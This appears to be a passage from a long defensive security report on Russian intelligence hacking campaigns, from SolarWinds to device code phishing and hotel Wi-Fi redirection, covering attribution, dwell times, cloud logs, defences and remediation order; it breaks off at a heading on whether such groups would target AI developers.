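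In April 2025, Volexity described suspected Russian hackers using this method against Microsoft 365 accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers phish OAuth codes, take over Microsoft 365 accounts*, the method relied heavily on one-to-one conversation because the hackers had to persuade each person to click a link and send back the resulting code. With the codes, they could add their own devices to Entra ID and download email. By June 2026, UNC6293 was using a similar approach, asking people for a web address or "verification code" after a real sign-in, according to The Hacker News' *Suspected Russian Hackers Abuse Google OAuth and WhatsApp Linking to Hijack Accounts* (2026).

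### UNC6293 and UNC7005

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (August 2026) provided an update on UNC6293 and described a second cluster, UNC7005, which Microsoft calls Storm-2945. Both mainly target people who work on diplomacy or study Russia, but their methods are quite different.

UNC6293 typically approaches fewer than five people at a time. It kept impersonating State Department officials after Google exposed it, and in October 2025 it was still using screenshots from that June, according to *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026). *Google flags Russian spies abusing real login features* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the group's earlier victims emailed their app passwords, while later ones had to enter them on a website that looked legitimate.

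UNC7005, which Google first identified in February 2026, is less careful and tries more techniques, sometimes several in the same month. In May 2026 it copied an invitation to GLOBSEC, a real security policy conference. The registration form asked guests to choose a wine for a fake dinner, then showed them a Microsoft device code. The hackers had forgotten to remove a reference to "Embassy security policy" from an earlier version of the form. After Google flagged the page, they revised it within days and blamed "technical difficulties".

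The cluster also used a version of the device code trick on WhatsApp, which lets people link a computer to the account on their phone. Fake pages told victims to link a device to join a secure call, open an encrypted chat or download a file, but the device belonged to the hackers. If a victim chose the call, the page asked for permission to use the microphone and camera, then recorded the victim and sent the recording to the hackers.

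Late that month UNC7005 sent a larger wave of messages to academics, diplomats and Russia researchers, mostly in the United States. The messages offered a "Summit Companion App" for reading a document in support of Ukraine. People who installed it got commercially available malware that steals passwords and cookies.

Many of the accounts these clusters target are personal. An employer's security team can't see sign-ins to a researcher's private Gmail account, or a first approach over an encrypted messaging app, even if the researcher uses both for work. Once the hackers break into an account, they can use it to write to the researcher's contacts, and the employer may learn of the break-in only when one of those contacts complains.

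### CaptiveCrunch, the hotel Wi-Fi campaign

Storm-2945 can also show people its requests without sending them a message. Since early May 2026, Microsoft has seen it redirect internet traffic on networks with captive portals, the systems that show hotel guests a welcome page before letting them online. Microsoft calls this campaign CaptiveCrunch.

A guest's laptop normally relies on the hotel's network to look up internet addresses. Hackers who control the hotel's Wi-Fi equipment can return false addresses that send the guest's browser to their own server instead of the intended website. *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company ReliaQuest, found compromised equipment, mostly at hotels, in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia.

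Some guests saw what looked like a browser or Windows update, or instructions for fixing a fault, and installed malware by following them. From 16 July, Microsoft saw some of the hackers' pages send people to a device code request instead, though ReliaQuest saw this in only a limited number of cases. These guests saw what looked like a Microsoft sign-in request while getting online, rather than after clicking a link in an email. Microsoft thought the setting might make the request more believable, which seems right, because people expect to click through a few screens before hotel Wi-Fi works.

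Storm-2945 had been registering its own devices in victims' organisations in other operations since February. Capraro and colleagues warn that such a device can keep its access after a password reset, so the organisation has to find and delete it.

ReliaQuest saw traffic to the compromised equipment from companies in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, and concluded that the hackers were after business travellers in general. That is a broader group than the SVR usually targets, but compromising a hotel's network exposes whoever is staying there, and the hackers could have decided later whose accounts were worth reading. Neither company published the number of victims.

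How the hackers got into the equipment is also uncertain. Microsoft noticed that many of the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suggested that the hackers might have reached a service the venues shared. ReliaQuest thought, with low to medium confidence, that they exploited weak or reused passwords on equipment whose controls were open to the internet. Only Microsoft's explanation would make this a supply-chain compromise in the full sense.

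### How sure is the link to the SVR?

Security companies attributed most of these campaigns to the SVR's group gradually, and some of them still have reservations.

| Date | Company | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Storm-2372 fits Russian interests and methods (moderate confidence) |
| June 2025 | Google | UNC6293 is associated with APT29 (low confidence) |
| July 2026 | ReliaQuest | The hotel campaign resembles the work of the GRU's APT28, but the evidence doesn't support a direct attribution |
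| 31 July 2026 | Microsoft | Storm-2372 is a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard |
| August 2026 | Google | UNC6293 and UNC7005 are linked to ICE RELIC (moderate confidence) |

For almost a year and a half, Microsoft had connected Storm-2372 to Russia but not to the SVR. Volexity had already judged with medium confidence in February 2025 that one of the several Russian groups it had seen using device codes was Midnight Blizzard. Articles from 2025 that attribute all this activity to APT29 went beyond most of the evidence available at the time. For example, Amazon attributed the app-password campaign to APT29 without mentioning that Google had low confidence in that attribution. For the case it reported itself, Amazon said only that it had found the hackers' web addresses with a tool it had built to look for APT29's infrastructure.

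Microsoft's case for Storm-2945 rests partly on the group's resemblance to Storm-2372, so a mistake about Storm-2372 would weaken both judgements. Google's evidence gives some separate support. According to Paganini, Google used internet addresses to link the hotel campaign to the fake GLOBSEC page, and found that UNC7005 had used an email address almost identical to one UNC6293 had used a year earlier. An imitator could have copied the address, though there is no obvious reason to do so.

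ReliaQuest had reason to consider the GRU, whose hackers had been altering the settings of home and small-office routers to steal Microsoft sign-ins until a disruption in April 2026. But it noted that the hotel hackers used different infrastructure and seemed less careful. The choice of method is weak evidence of which service was responsible, because Russian services can read about each other's operations in public reports.

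Two other Russian clusters are easy to confuse with these. UNC5976, described in the same August report from Google, also collects OAuth tokens but focuses on military and aerospace targets, particularly in Ukraine and Armenia. Google doesn't link it to ICE RELIC. COLD RELIC, despite the similar name, is the FSB-linked group also called Cold River.

Device code phishing no longer suggests that a government is responsible. Proofpoint found that from 2020 to about 2022 its users were mostly security testers, with an occasional criminal or spy. Criminals now use it widely, helped by AI tools that write convincing messages. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* describes a campaign that began on 2 March 2026 and targeted 344 organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany. An organisation that finds an unexpected device code sign-in in its records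 should treat it as a break-in, but without other evidence it can't tell whether a spy or a criminal was responsible. Many organisations could block device code sign-ins altogether, since few of their staff ever need them.

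## How long did the intruders go unnoticed, and what exposed them?

The SVR intrusions with known dates went unnoticed for between six weeks and about two years. Security staff call the time from an intruder's first access to its discovery "dwell time". In most of the cases below, someone outside the organisation either noticed the intruders first or prompted the search that found them.

| Intrusion | Earliest known access | Discovery | Length | Who noticed |
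|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds' own network | 4 September 2019, later revised to about January 2019 | 12 December 2020, public the next day | 466 days to the public announcement, or about 23 months on the revised date | FireEye, a customer |
| FireEye | 28 July 2020 | November 2020 | About four months | Its own security staff |
| Justice Department email | About 7 May 2020 | 24 December 2020 | About seven and a half months | The department, after the campaign became public |
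| Companies with GoldMax or TrailBlazer malware | Mid-2019 | Mid-2021 | About two years | CrowdStrike, while investigating later activity |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise email | May 2023 | 12 December 2023 | About seven months | Somebody the company has not named |
| Microsoft email | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | Six to seven weeks | Microsoft's security team |

### What the lengths measure

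The intruders spent 466 days inside SolarWinds' network, which gave them time to prepare. No customer had the backdoor for that long, because the first update containing it did not go out until March 2020. WIRED estimated that the intruders spent between four and nine months inside the victims' own networks, and that time determined how much email they could read.

The delay before a campaign becomes public also matters, because until then other organisations don't know what to look for. FireEye published its findings a day after telling SolarWinds. Microsoft took a week to announce its own breach, and Board Cybersecurity lists a six-week gap between Hewlett Packard Enterprise's discovery and its disclosure.

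Most of these durations are minimums. SolarWinds' records did not go back far enough to show whether the intrusion there began before January 2019. Some intrusions are hard to date at all. In late 2019 the security company Volexity removed the group from an American think tank's network, but the hackers returned through a backdoor they had planted there three years earlier. Volexity removed them again, and in June 2020 they came back through Orion. DomainTools, a company that studies internet infrastructure, quotes Volexity as saying the group had stayed in some networks "undetected for several years".

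CrowdStrike discovered the two-year intrusions through an obscure Windows record. Many Windows servers list which accounts have used their services, and from where, and keep that list for up to three years. The intruders kept using the same accounts, so CrowdStrike could trace them back through the list. One account had connected two years earlier from a machine where it did not belong. That led investigators to more compromised computers, some still running malware from that time. Vumetric's *Russian APT29 hackers' stealthy malware undetected for years* (2022) dates the discovery to mid-2021. CrowdStrike also found that the group had stolen passwords from one victim several times, months apart and by different methods, presumably because old passwords stop working over such a long intrusion.

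This table includes only the intrusions that somebody found, so it is a poor guide to how long the SVR usually stays hidden. The longest began in 2019 and the shortest in 2023, but this doesn't show that the group's stays are getting shorter. Any recent intrusion that has already been discovered must have been short, while a long one that began in the same year may still be going on. Microsoft also has more security staff and better records than almost any other victim. In its first alert on the SolarWinds campaign, CISA thought the intruders probably had other ways in that nobody had yet discovered.

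Long stays occur in intrusions linked to the FSB as well as the SVR. In late 2025, the FSB-linked group COLD RELIC took over an administrator's account at an American organisation, downloaded its entire cloud drive and staff directories, and stayed for several months. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations*, reports that the hackers kept reading email through third-party applications and regained access after the organisation changed passwords and ended users' sessions. This year they used the stolen data to pose as an employee and break into an account at a second organisation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *COLD RELIC* (2026) describes the cases as part of a series of linked intrusions over the past year.

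### The Justice Department's missed warning

The SolarWinds campaign was nearly discovered six months earlier than it was. In late May 2020 the US Justice Department noticed that a server running a trial copy of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. It asked Mandiant, which FireEye then owned, to find out whether someone had hacked the server, and also brought in Microsoft.

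The investigators suspected that an intruder had exploited a flaw in Orion, so they contacted SolarWinds. The company's engineers looked for a vulnerability in their code and found none. They were probably looking in the wrong place, since the source code in the repository was clean. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped corresponding in July without having found the cause, and the department bought Orion in August.

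This closely resembles the first of two support cases that SolarWinds later thought might be connected with SUNBURST. SolarWinds dated the second case to November 2020.

Mandiant installed a tainted version of Orion on its own network on 28 July, around the time it was helping the department. When WIRED asked why FireEye had not mentioned the earlier case in December, a spokesperson said only that the company had identified other compromised customers by then.

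Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* is a little unfair in saying that the department didn't realise what it had detected "and so ignored it", because the department hired one of the best investigators available and says it told CISA. The NSA did not hear about the case until January 2021, and nobody seems to have connected it with the think tank where Volexity was also investigating an Orion server that summer. Volexity suspected a backdoor but couldn't find one.

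A third organisation, the American security company Palo Alto Networks, had the same clue. On 29 September 2020 an Orion server there looked up the domain that SUNBURST used to contact the intruders. Six days later the server downloaded another program, which the company's software blocked before it could run. Palo Alto Networks asked SolarWinds about the attempt, but the two companies did not find the cause, and Palo Alto Networks treated it as isolated. The tainted update was still on thousands of other networks.

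The Justice Department's enquiry may have prompted the intruders to remove their tool from SolarWinds' build server. They removed it on 4 June 2020, only days after the department noticed the traffic, and they were monitoring SolarWinds' email. In January 2021 an FBI official reportedly suggested that they had seen the enquiry and been scared off. This is a guess, and it can be right only if the investigators contacted SolarWinds within about a week. The intruders may instead have been cleaning up, since they had already delivered their backdoor to thousands of customers.

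The department later said that hackers could read compromised email accounts from about 7 May to 27 December 2020, including accounts at 27 US attorneys' offices. They may have reached about 3 per cent of its Office 365 mailboxes. Sources differ on whether this was part of the SolarWinds campaign. If it was, the hackers kept their access for two weeks after SUNBURST became public.

### FireEye and the second phone

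FireEye's discovery began with an alert that an employee appeared to have registered a second phone to receive the codes staff used to sign in to the company's network. Employees often register new phones when a popular model comes out, so the alert was easy to dismiss. FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered a new phone. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) dates the alert to late November, while later reporting puts it on 10 November.

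The phone had no number attached to it. Somebody had also used it to sign in from an address in Florida while the employee was signed in from his home in another state, and he could not have been in both places.

More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation. On 8 December the company announced that hackers working for a government had stolen some of the tools it used to test customers' security, but it still did not know how they had got in. After exhausting nearly every other lead, the investigators turned to an Orion server that had briefly contacted an unknown system months earlier. They took apart the software's 18,000 files and found the backdoor in about a day.

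The Justice Department's investigators had started from much the same clue. FireEye had a stronger reason to keep going because it already knew intruders were inside its network and had ruled out the other explanations. It also had staff who could read compiled programs, which most organisations don't. It was partly luck that the intruders stole from a company with those skills.

Mandia told Congress that the other victims "had no idea they had been compromised" until the authorities or a business partner told them. He argued that companies are slow to share what they find because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and proposed a confidential reporting scheme like the one American aviation uses for safety incidents. His own company stood to gain from legal protection for such reports, but his argument is supported by events in the summer of 2020, when several organisations each had part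 of the evidence and only SolarWinds had heard from more than one of them.

### What cloud records can show

When intruders sign in to the cloud from their own computers, investigators depend on records that the cloud service keeps, chiefly:

- the sign-in log, which records who signed in, when, from what address and to which application
- the directory-change log, which records changes to the tenant, such as a new user, a new credential on an application or an altered federation setting
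- the mailbox-access log, which records which person or program opened which messages.

Knowing Midnight Blizzard's habits helped Microsoft's investigators when they searched their own logs. After the breach, Microsoft published a list of alerts that could help other organisations find similar activity. Many of these alerts combine different kinds of records.

A new credential may be innocent on its own, and so may heavy email access, since an archiving product may read thousands of messages a day. But if an application gets a new credential and starts requesting far more email within a few days, somebody may have taken it over. One of Microsoft's alerts is triggered by that sequence, and another by a user who creates an application that opens mailboxes after a sign-in that seemed risky. Either could have applied to the group's known methods, though such an alert is only a reason to investigate.

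Each type of record has limits when used alone. Microsoft's password-spraying alert appears only after a guess has succeeded, when the intruder is already in the account. A sign-in from an unfamiliar place is weak evidence of an intrusion if the user travels often. The mailbox log can show that a program opened a message, but not whether the access was legitimate.

Cloud records can also lead investigators back to the victim's own network. Most of CrowdStrike's investigations of the SolarWinds intruders began with suspicious activity in Office 365. In several, the sign-ins came from servers inside the victim's network, including the machines that manage a Windows network's accounts. Sign-ins from inside the network would normally look reassuring, but CrowdStrike's staff asked why anyone would open email from a server. They found that the intruders had used a different stolen account for each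 step of their route, so no single account's history showed the whole route.

### A sign-in with no matching token

Comparing records from two places is also the best way to catch a forged sign-in. Suppose a company uses federation to connect its own identity server to Microsoft's cloud. The cloud's log shows that the finance director signed in successfully, with MFA, at 2.14 on a Tuesday morning, and nothing about the sign-in looks wrong.

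An investigator could check it as follows:

1. Make sure that this was a new federated sign-in. If the director's laptop was only renewing an existing session, it would not have contacted the company's server.
2. Search the identity server's log for a token issued to the director just before 2.14. A real sign-in should have left one, because the server has to write the token before the cloud can accept it.
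3. If there is no such entry, search the logs of any other identity servers the company runs, and make sure that the clocks on all the machines agree.
4. If there is still no entry, and no gap in the logs, treat the token as a probable forgery.

The investigator would then need to find out whether someone had copied the signing key or added another identity provider to the tenant's settings, and look up everything else the supposed finance director did that night.

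This check works only if the company had already turned on detailed logging on its identity server and kept the records. An intruder with administrator rights on that server might also delete them, so the company should keep a copy on another machine. The check would probably fail against MagicWeb, because the altered server issued the intruders' tokens itself and could well have logged a matching entry for each one.

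### How long the records last, and who pays for them

A standard Microsoft licence kept only 90 days of audit records. A customer with that licence who learned of SUNBURST on 13 December 2020 could therefore look back only to mid-September, although it might have installed the backdoor in March. Many of the affected American agencies had reportedly also kept poor records of their own networks, and could not tell how far the intruders had gone or what they had taken. In August 2021 the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most logs searchable for a year, and then in storage for another 18 months.

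The mailbox-access log also cost extra, because it came only with Microsoft's premium licences. At the House hearing in February 2021 where Mandia testified, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether the company was making a profit on better logs. Smith replied that Microsoft was a business and aimed to earn a return on everything it did except its charitable work.

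Charging extra for detailed logs is hard to defend when they are the only evidence of a break-in and customers can't get them any other way. Customers can't collect the logs themselves, because the mailboxes are on Microsoft's machines. They also can't know in advance that they will need the logs, and can't buy them afterwards for the period that matters. There is still a case for charging, since detailed logs take up a lot of storage and most customers never look at them.

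The argument largely ended after a different intrusion. In June 2023 the State Department, which paid for the premium logs, noticed an unfamiliar program opening its email. Its report led Microsoft to a Chinese group that was reading customers' mail with a stolen Microsoft signing key. Victims with cheaper licences did not have these logs. In July, under pressure from CISA and members of Congress, Microsoft said it would give standard customers more detailed logs at no extra charge and keep their audit records for 180 days. In January 2024 it noted that its own investigators had found Midnight Blizzard using logging that was among the features it had opened to more customers. All federal agencies had the expanded logs by February.

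That was an improvement, but 180 days is still shorter than several of the stays in the table. At Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a search on the day of the warning would have reached back only to mid-June, about a month after the thefts began. The company dated the thefts to May, so it must have had older records or other evidence. Microsoft keeps the separate sign-in log in Entra ID for only 30 days with a paid licence and seven days without one. Organisations that want to keep the records longer have to copy them to their own storage and pay for it.

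### Free tools for searching the records

Reading these logs by hand is slow, and in December 2020 few organisations knew what to look for. Over the next few weeks, CISA and two security companies released free tools that searched a tenant for signs of the SolarWinds intruders. In 2023, CISA released a broader tool that it had built with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

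| Tool | Released | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (CISA) | December 2020 | Audit-log entries that suggest forged tokens, changed federation settings or new credentials on applications |
| CrowdStrike Reporting Tool for Azure | December 2020 | Current settings, such as applications' permissions, mail forwarding and who can open other people's mailboxes |
| Azure AD Investigator (Mandiant) | January 2021 | Suspicious federation settings, application credentials and mailbox permissions |
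| Untitled Goose Tool (CISA) | March 2023 | Sign-in logs, audit logs and settings, exported from Entra ID, Azure and Microsoft 365 for analysts to search |

Tools that examine settings can find changes that are no longer in the logs, such as a secret added to an application two years ago. Google's guidance on these intrusions also lists a simpler method, in which an intruder can change the permissions on a person's inbox so that any other user can read it. The intruder then needs only one ordinary account to keep reading, and the changed permission stays in the mailbox settings until somebody removes it.

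The three older tools depend on packages of administration commands that Microsoft retired during 2025, so unmodified copies can no longer make all their checks. Untitled Goose relies mainly on newer interfaces and is the better starting point of the two CISA tools. The analyst must still interpret most of the evidence it collects, which requires knowing, for example, which of the company's applications should be reading email.

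## Which defences would have stopped these intrusions?

Most of the known intrusions included at least one step that an ordinary precaution could have blocked. No single defence would have stopped them all, because the SVR's hackers got in by several routes and usually had more than one way to keep their access.

| Defence | What it could have blocked | What it would have missed | Cost of running it |
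|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys and hardware keys | The guessed password at Microsoft; repeated prompts; fake support staff | Forged tokens, device codes, stolen cookies | Setting up every user, and helping those who lose a device |
| Blocking device codes | Storm-2372's fake meetings; some of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks | OAuth code and app-password phishing | Exceptions for equipment without a keyboard |
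| Limits on device registration | Intruders adding their own devices | Email read with tokens they already had | IT staff register more devices themselves |
| Tokens bound to one device | Stolen cookies and tokens used on another computer | Malware on the same device | Some programs may not support it |
| Short lifetimes and fast revocation | Long use of one stolen token | An intruder nobody has noticed | More frequent sign-ins |
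| Retiring AD FS | Golden SAML with a stolen AD FS key; FoggyWeb; MagicWeb | Credentials added to applications | Moving every connected application |
| Signing keys in hardware | Copying the key | MagicWeb | Buying and maintaining the hardware |
| Reviewing applications' permissions | The test application at Microsoft | Misuse of an application that needs its permissions | Staff time, repeated regularly |
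| Deleting unused tenants | The test tenant at Microsoft | Weak accounts in tenants still in use | An accurate inventory |
| Limited, expiring administrator rights | Much of the access through resellers | Misuse of rights that are still valid | Regular requests and renewals |
| Comparing separate builds | The backdoor in Orion | A change to the source code itself | A second build system |
| Signed build records | No known SVR case | SUNSPOT | Signing and checking every release |

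### Passkeys, device codes and registered devices

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of keys. The user's phone or computer creates the pair, keeps the private key and gives the public one to the identity provider. At each sign-in, the identity provider sends a new random number, and the device signs it with the private key after the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A hardware key works the same way but keeps the private key in a small separate device.

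Signing in with a passkey involves no password that an intruder could guess and no phone prompt that the user could approve by mistake. A fake website can't collect a usable signature either, because the browser ties each signature to the address of the site that requested it. These advantages depend on turning off the older methods, because an intruder can target the password instead if the account still accepts one alone.

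Microsoft supports synced passkeys, which are available on all of a person's devices, and device-bound ones, which stay on a single device. A synced passkey makes it easier to recover from losing a phone, but its security depends partly on the account that syncs it. Administrators have good reason to accept the inconvenience of a device-bound passkey or hardware key.

Neither kind helps against a forged token, because the forger never signs in. An organisation may still be able to block the forgery, because Microsoft 365 also checks federated tokens against any rules the customer has set about who may sign in and from where, according to Mandiant's *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*. Mandiant recommends accepting administrators' sign-ins only from trusted addresses. That would stop a forger working from a rented server, but not the intruders whom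 CrowdStrike traced to servers inside their victims' networks.

Passkeys also fail against device code phishing, because the victim completes a genuine sign-in. Microsoft therefore recommends blocking device code sign-ins except where the organisation needs them, for example for a meeting-room screen. This is probably the cheapest measure in the table, but it doesn't protect personal accounts or people who give the hackers an OAuth code or an app password.

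Microsoft also suggests limiting who may register new devices with the organisation. This could have stopped Storm-2372 from registering its own devices, but the hackers could still have read email with the tokens they had already collected.

### What can a stolen token still do?

A device-bound token works only on a device that can prove it has a particular private key, ideally one stored in a chip from which software can't copy it. The browser cookies stolen during the SolarWinds campaign would have been of little use on another computer if the services had required this proof.

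Malware can get around device binding by working from the victim's own device. CornFlake, a remote-control program that Microsoft found in the hotel Wi-Fi campaign, could run commands, record keystrokes and take screenshots on an infected laptop, so its operators could see what the user saw without moving a token. Device binding also doesn't help when the intruder's own computer receives the token, as happens in device code phishing.

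Short access token lifetimes limit the damage from a theft, but a thief who also has the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens. If refresh tokens expire sooner, people have to sign in more often and may stop reading the sign-in requests.

Administrators can't revoke an access token early, as CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) warns, but Microsoft has partly closed this gap with continuous access evaluation, a system in which Entra ID warns other services about important changes almost immediately. A service that receives a warning can refuse a token even though its signature and expiry date are still valid. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) lists the events that prompt a warning:

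- an administrator disables or deletes the account
- somebody changes or resets its password
- somebody turns on MFA for it
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's software rates the user as high risk.

The system has been generally available since January 2022, but a service that doesn't take part will keep accepting the token until it expires. Fast revocation also depends on a person or software detecting the theft. The intruders at Microsoft went undetected for six or seven weeks.

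### Protecting the keys that sign tokens

Microsoft says its incident responders have dealt with multiple thefts of signing keys from federation servers. An organisation removes this risk when it retires AD FS, Microsoft's federation software. CISA told agencies affected by the SolarWinds campaign to avoid federation whenever possible. The change takes work because staff may sign in to dozens of applications through AD FS, and each application needs a new sign-in method.

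Microsoft itself was slow to finish retiring AD FS. It reported in its November 2025 progress list that it had retired AD FS in its "productivity environment", the systems its employees use for everyday work. The SolarWinds campaign had shown almost five years earlier what attackers could do with a stolen AD FS key.

Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* warns organisations that keep AD FS to assume that an intruder who takes over their network can get the signing key unless it is in a hardware security module. The AD FS server also needs protection from malware such as MagicWeb. Mandiant recommends letting even fewer people administer the server than the rest of the Windows network, and barring their accounts from less secure machines, where an intruder might steal their passwords.

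Customers who leave AD FS depend on how Microsoft protects its own keys. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it was keeping the token-signing keys for Entra ID and consumer accounts in hardware security modules. By November it had moved about 95 per cent of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing, which protects data in memory while it is in use. In a paper on its identity security plans, Microsoft also promised to isolate its key-management systems from the rest of its production network and to stop backups and automatic crash reports from carrying data out of them.

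### Forgotten applications and tenants

The breach at Microsoft depended on an old application whose permissions nobody had removed. Microsoft now advises customers to scrutinise any highly privileged account or application that is unknown, unused or has more access than it needs. Applications that act without a signed-in user need particular attention. Such a review might also have caught the dormant email product that the SolarWinds intruders used to read Malwarebytes' messages.

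Permission reviews are less useful when an intruder takes over an application that the company needs. A backup program, for example, has to read every mailbox, so its permissions will look correct even after the intruder has added a credential to it. The reviewer also has to check the application's credentials and ask who added each one.

Deleting an unused tenant removes all its accounts and applications, including forgotten accounts with weak passwords. An administrator first has to know that the tenant exists and confirm that nothing depends on it. Companies still need somewhere to test software, and Microsoft has created separate tenants for testing, development and demonstrations, with strict access controls. That seems better than expecting every team to secure its own test tenant.

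### Can a supplier prove that its software is clean?

Customers have more control over a reseller's access than over a software maker's build process. They can remove a reseller they no longer use, restrict an active one to the roles it needs, and let those roles expire. Inside its own network, an organisation can give administrators their powers only for the length of a task. After the SolarWinds campaign, CISA recommended that agencies do this and require a second proof of identity each time. An intruder who steals an administrator's password between tasks may then get an account with no special rights. The restriction offers much less protection if the intruder waits until the administrator is working or can approve requests.

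Suppliers can detect tampering like SUNSPOT's by building the same source code in two separate environments and comparing the results, as SolarWinds began doing after the attack.

The comparison is difficult because two builds can differ even when nobody has tampered with them. A compiler may record the time or a folder name in the finished program, for instance. Developers have to remove or explain each difference, because otherwise staff will get used to ignoring mismatches. The two environments also need different administrators and credentials, since an intruder who controls both can make the same change in each. The comparison won't detect a backdoor in the source code repository, because both builds will contain it.

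A signed build record, often called provenance, identifies which source code went into a program, which system built it and when, and includes a digital fingerprint of the finished file. Before installing an update, a customer or an automated tool can check that the file matches the record and came from the supplier's official build system. This check would expose a file that someone had swapped after the build or produced on another machine.

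A signed build record probably wouldn't have exposed SUNBURST. SolarWinds' real build server compiled the altered program from what appeared to be the correct version of the source code, so its record could have had a valid signature and still been wrong about the code the compiler read. Build records are more trustworthy if a separate system creates them and each build runs on a fresh machine that the supplier deletes afterwards. SUNSPOT would then have had to infect the template for those machines or get back in for every build.

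Microsoft's published measures mostly control who can change and release code. In November 2025 it reported that nearly all its production build processes, and 94 per cent of its release processes, used centrally managed templates. Almost all changes to production code included a check that a person was present. These are sensible precautions against the use of stolen developer accounts, but a tool like SUNSPOT doesn't need to submit a code change. The November report gives no figure for comparing separate builds.

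### How far has Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative got?

The Secure Future Initiative is Microsoft's multiyear programme to improve the security of the company and its products. The figures in the table come from Microsoft's April and November 2025 reports, including *Securing our future* (2025), and from *Securing our future* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant MFA, such as passkeys | 92% of employees' everyday accounts in April; 99.6% of employees and devices in November | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
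| Credentials isolated so that they can't be used across tenants or environments | About 94% in April; about 98% in November | 98.7% |
| Keeping build processes away from unapproved outside software | About 89% complete in November | 83% of build processes |
| Unused applications removed | 83,000 reported in November | 1.4 million |

Microsoft had removed 6.3 million unused tenants by April 2025 and reported removing another 560,000 in November. The sheer number helps explain why it lost track of the one that the SVR's hackers found.

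The figure for credential isolation is probably the most relevant to that breach, in which the hackers used an application in one tenant to get into another. An improvement from 94 to 98.7 per cent would close most of the remaining paths if the company counted the same things each time, but the hackers needed only one. Similarly, if Microsoft had 500,000 pairs of users and devices, an MFA figure of 99.97 per cent would leave 150 without that protection. It is also unclear from the published wording whether the MFA figure covers test accounts that belong to no particular employee.

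Microsoft has changed what it counts from one report to the next, so some of the apparent trends mean little. The fall from 89 to 83 per cent in the third row may reflect a new definition rather than a setback. The jump in the number of applications removed may be partly due to the reports covering different periods.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve that have made significant progress. The November list had 29 objectives, so this overall count leaves out eleven unless Microsoft has merged or dropped some since then.

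Outside opinion is divided. Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, commenting on the April 2025 report, called the spread of phishing-resistant MFA good progress and said Microsoft had clearly invested a lot of time, money and thought. Schmidt, in *Microsofts Secure Future Initiative*, a column for the German technology site heise, dismissed the programme as "security theater". He pointed out that the Cyber Safety Review Board, an official American inquiry, had found Microsoft systematically careless about security.

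Neither commentator had tested Microsoft's systems, and there seems to be no public independent audit of the figures. The programme does address the weaknesses that the SVR's hackers used, and removing millions of tenants is a substantive change. It is harder to judge how much safer the company is as a result, because nearly all the figures measure how widely it has introduced a control, not how often its own testers can still get from a forgotten account to an executive's mailbox.

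### In what order should responders remove an intruder?

Once intruders are inside, the order of the repairs matters almost as much as the repairs themselves. Mandiant's plan for organisations that connect their own network to Microsoft 365 starts with that network, because intruders often find secrets there that they use to enter the cloud. The white paper warns that there is "no formal security boundary" between the network and the cloud, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Microsoft's response centre reportedly gave Andrew Harris for not acting on Golden SAML.

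Together with Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromises* (2020), the plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Set up communications that the intruders can't read, then look for all the ways they could get back in.
2. Cut off their remote access to the organisation's network, remove their backdoors and unregister any MFA devices they added.
3. Replace passwords and other secrets on that network, starting with the most powerful.
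4. Replace the federation signing keys twice, or end federation.
5. Reset the credentials of affected cloud accounts.
6. Remove any identity providers and application credentials that the intruders added.
7. Revoke everyone's refresh tokens, so that all users have to sign in again.
8. Check who can read other people's mailboxes or act as other users.

Step 4 calls for two replacements because Microsoft's cloud normally keeps the previous certificate for a while to give connected services time to switch. After a single replacement, an intruder with the old key could still forge tokens. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) warns that replacing the certificates can interrupt sign-ins until every connected service has the new ones. Microsoft considers it safest to end federation and manage accounts in the cloud while responders clean the organisation's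 own network.

Responders leave revoking tokens until late for a similar reason. If the intruders still had a signing key or an administrator's password, they could sign in again and collect new tokens within minutes.

CISA set a somewhat different order. It told agencies to disconnect from the internet first, then to reset, also twice, the account that Windows uses to protect its internal sign-in passes. Agencies could remove malware while waiting for those resets to spread through the network. In both plans, responders revoke tokens en masse only after they have dealt with the powerful accounts.

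A password reset alone covers only part of step 3 or step 5, and the intruders' forged tokens, application secrets and registered devices still work afterwards.

A password reset can leave even ordinary stolen tokens working. When a user changes a password, Entra ID cancels the refresh tokens issued when the user signed in with a password. According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, it keeps tokens from sign-ins without a password and tokens belonging to applications that hold their own secret. An employee who normally signs in with a passkey might therefore change her password after a theft and leave the stolen token working, so an administrator has to revoke it separately.

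Responders also have to decide when they know enough to act. If they act too soon, they may miss a backdoor and warn the intruders, but while they wait, the intruders can keep reading email. Microsoft says an organisation can regain control with high confidence even after an incomplete investigation, but doing so significantly disrupts its business. In Microsoft's experience, most organisations choose to repair what the investigation has found.

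CISA left each agency's senior leaders to decide whether the work had been thorough enough to reconnect. Agencies then had 60 days to tighten control of their administrators' accounts, which CISA warned would probably disrupt their operations again.

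## Would Russian foreign intelligence target frontier AI developers?

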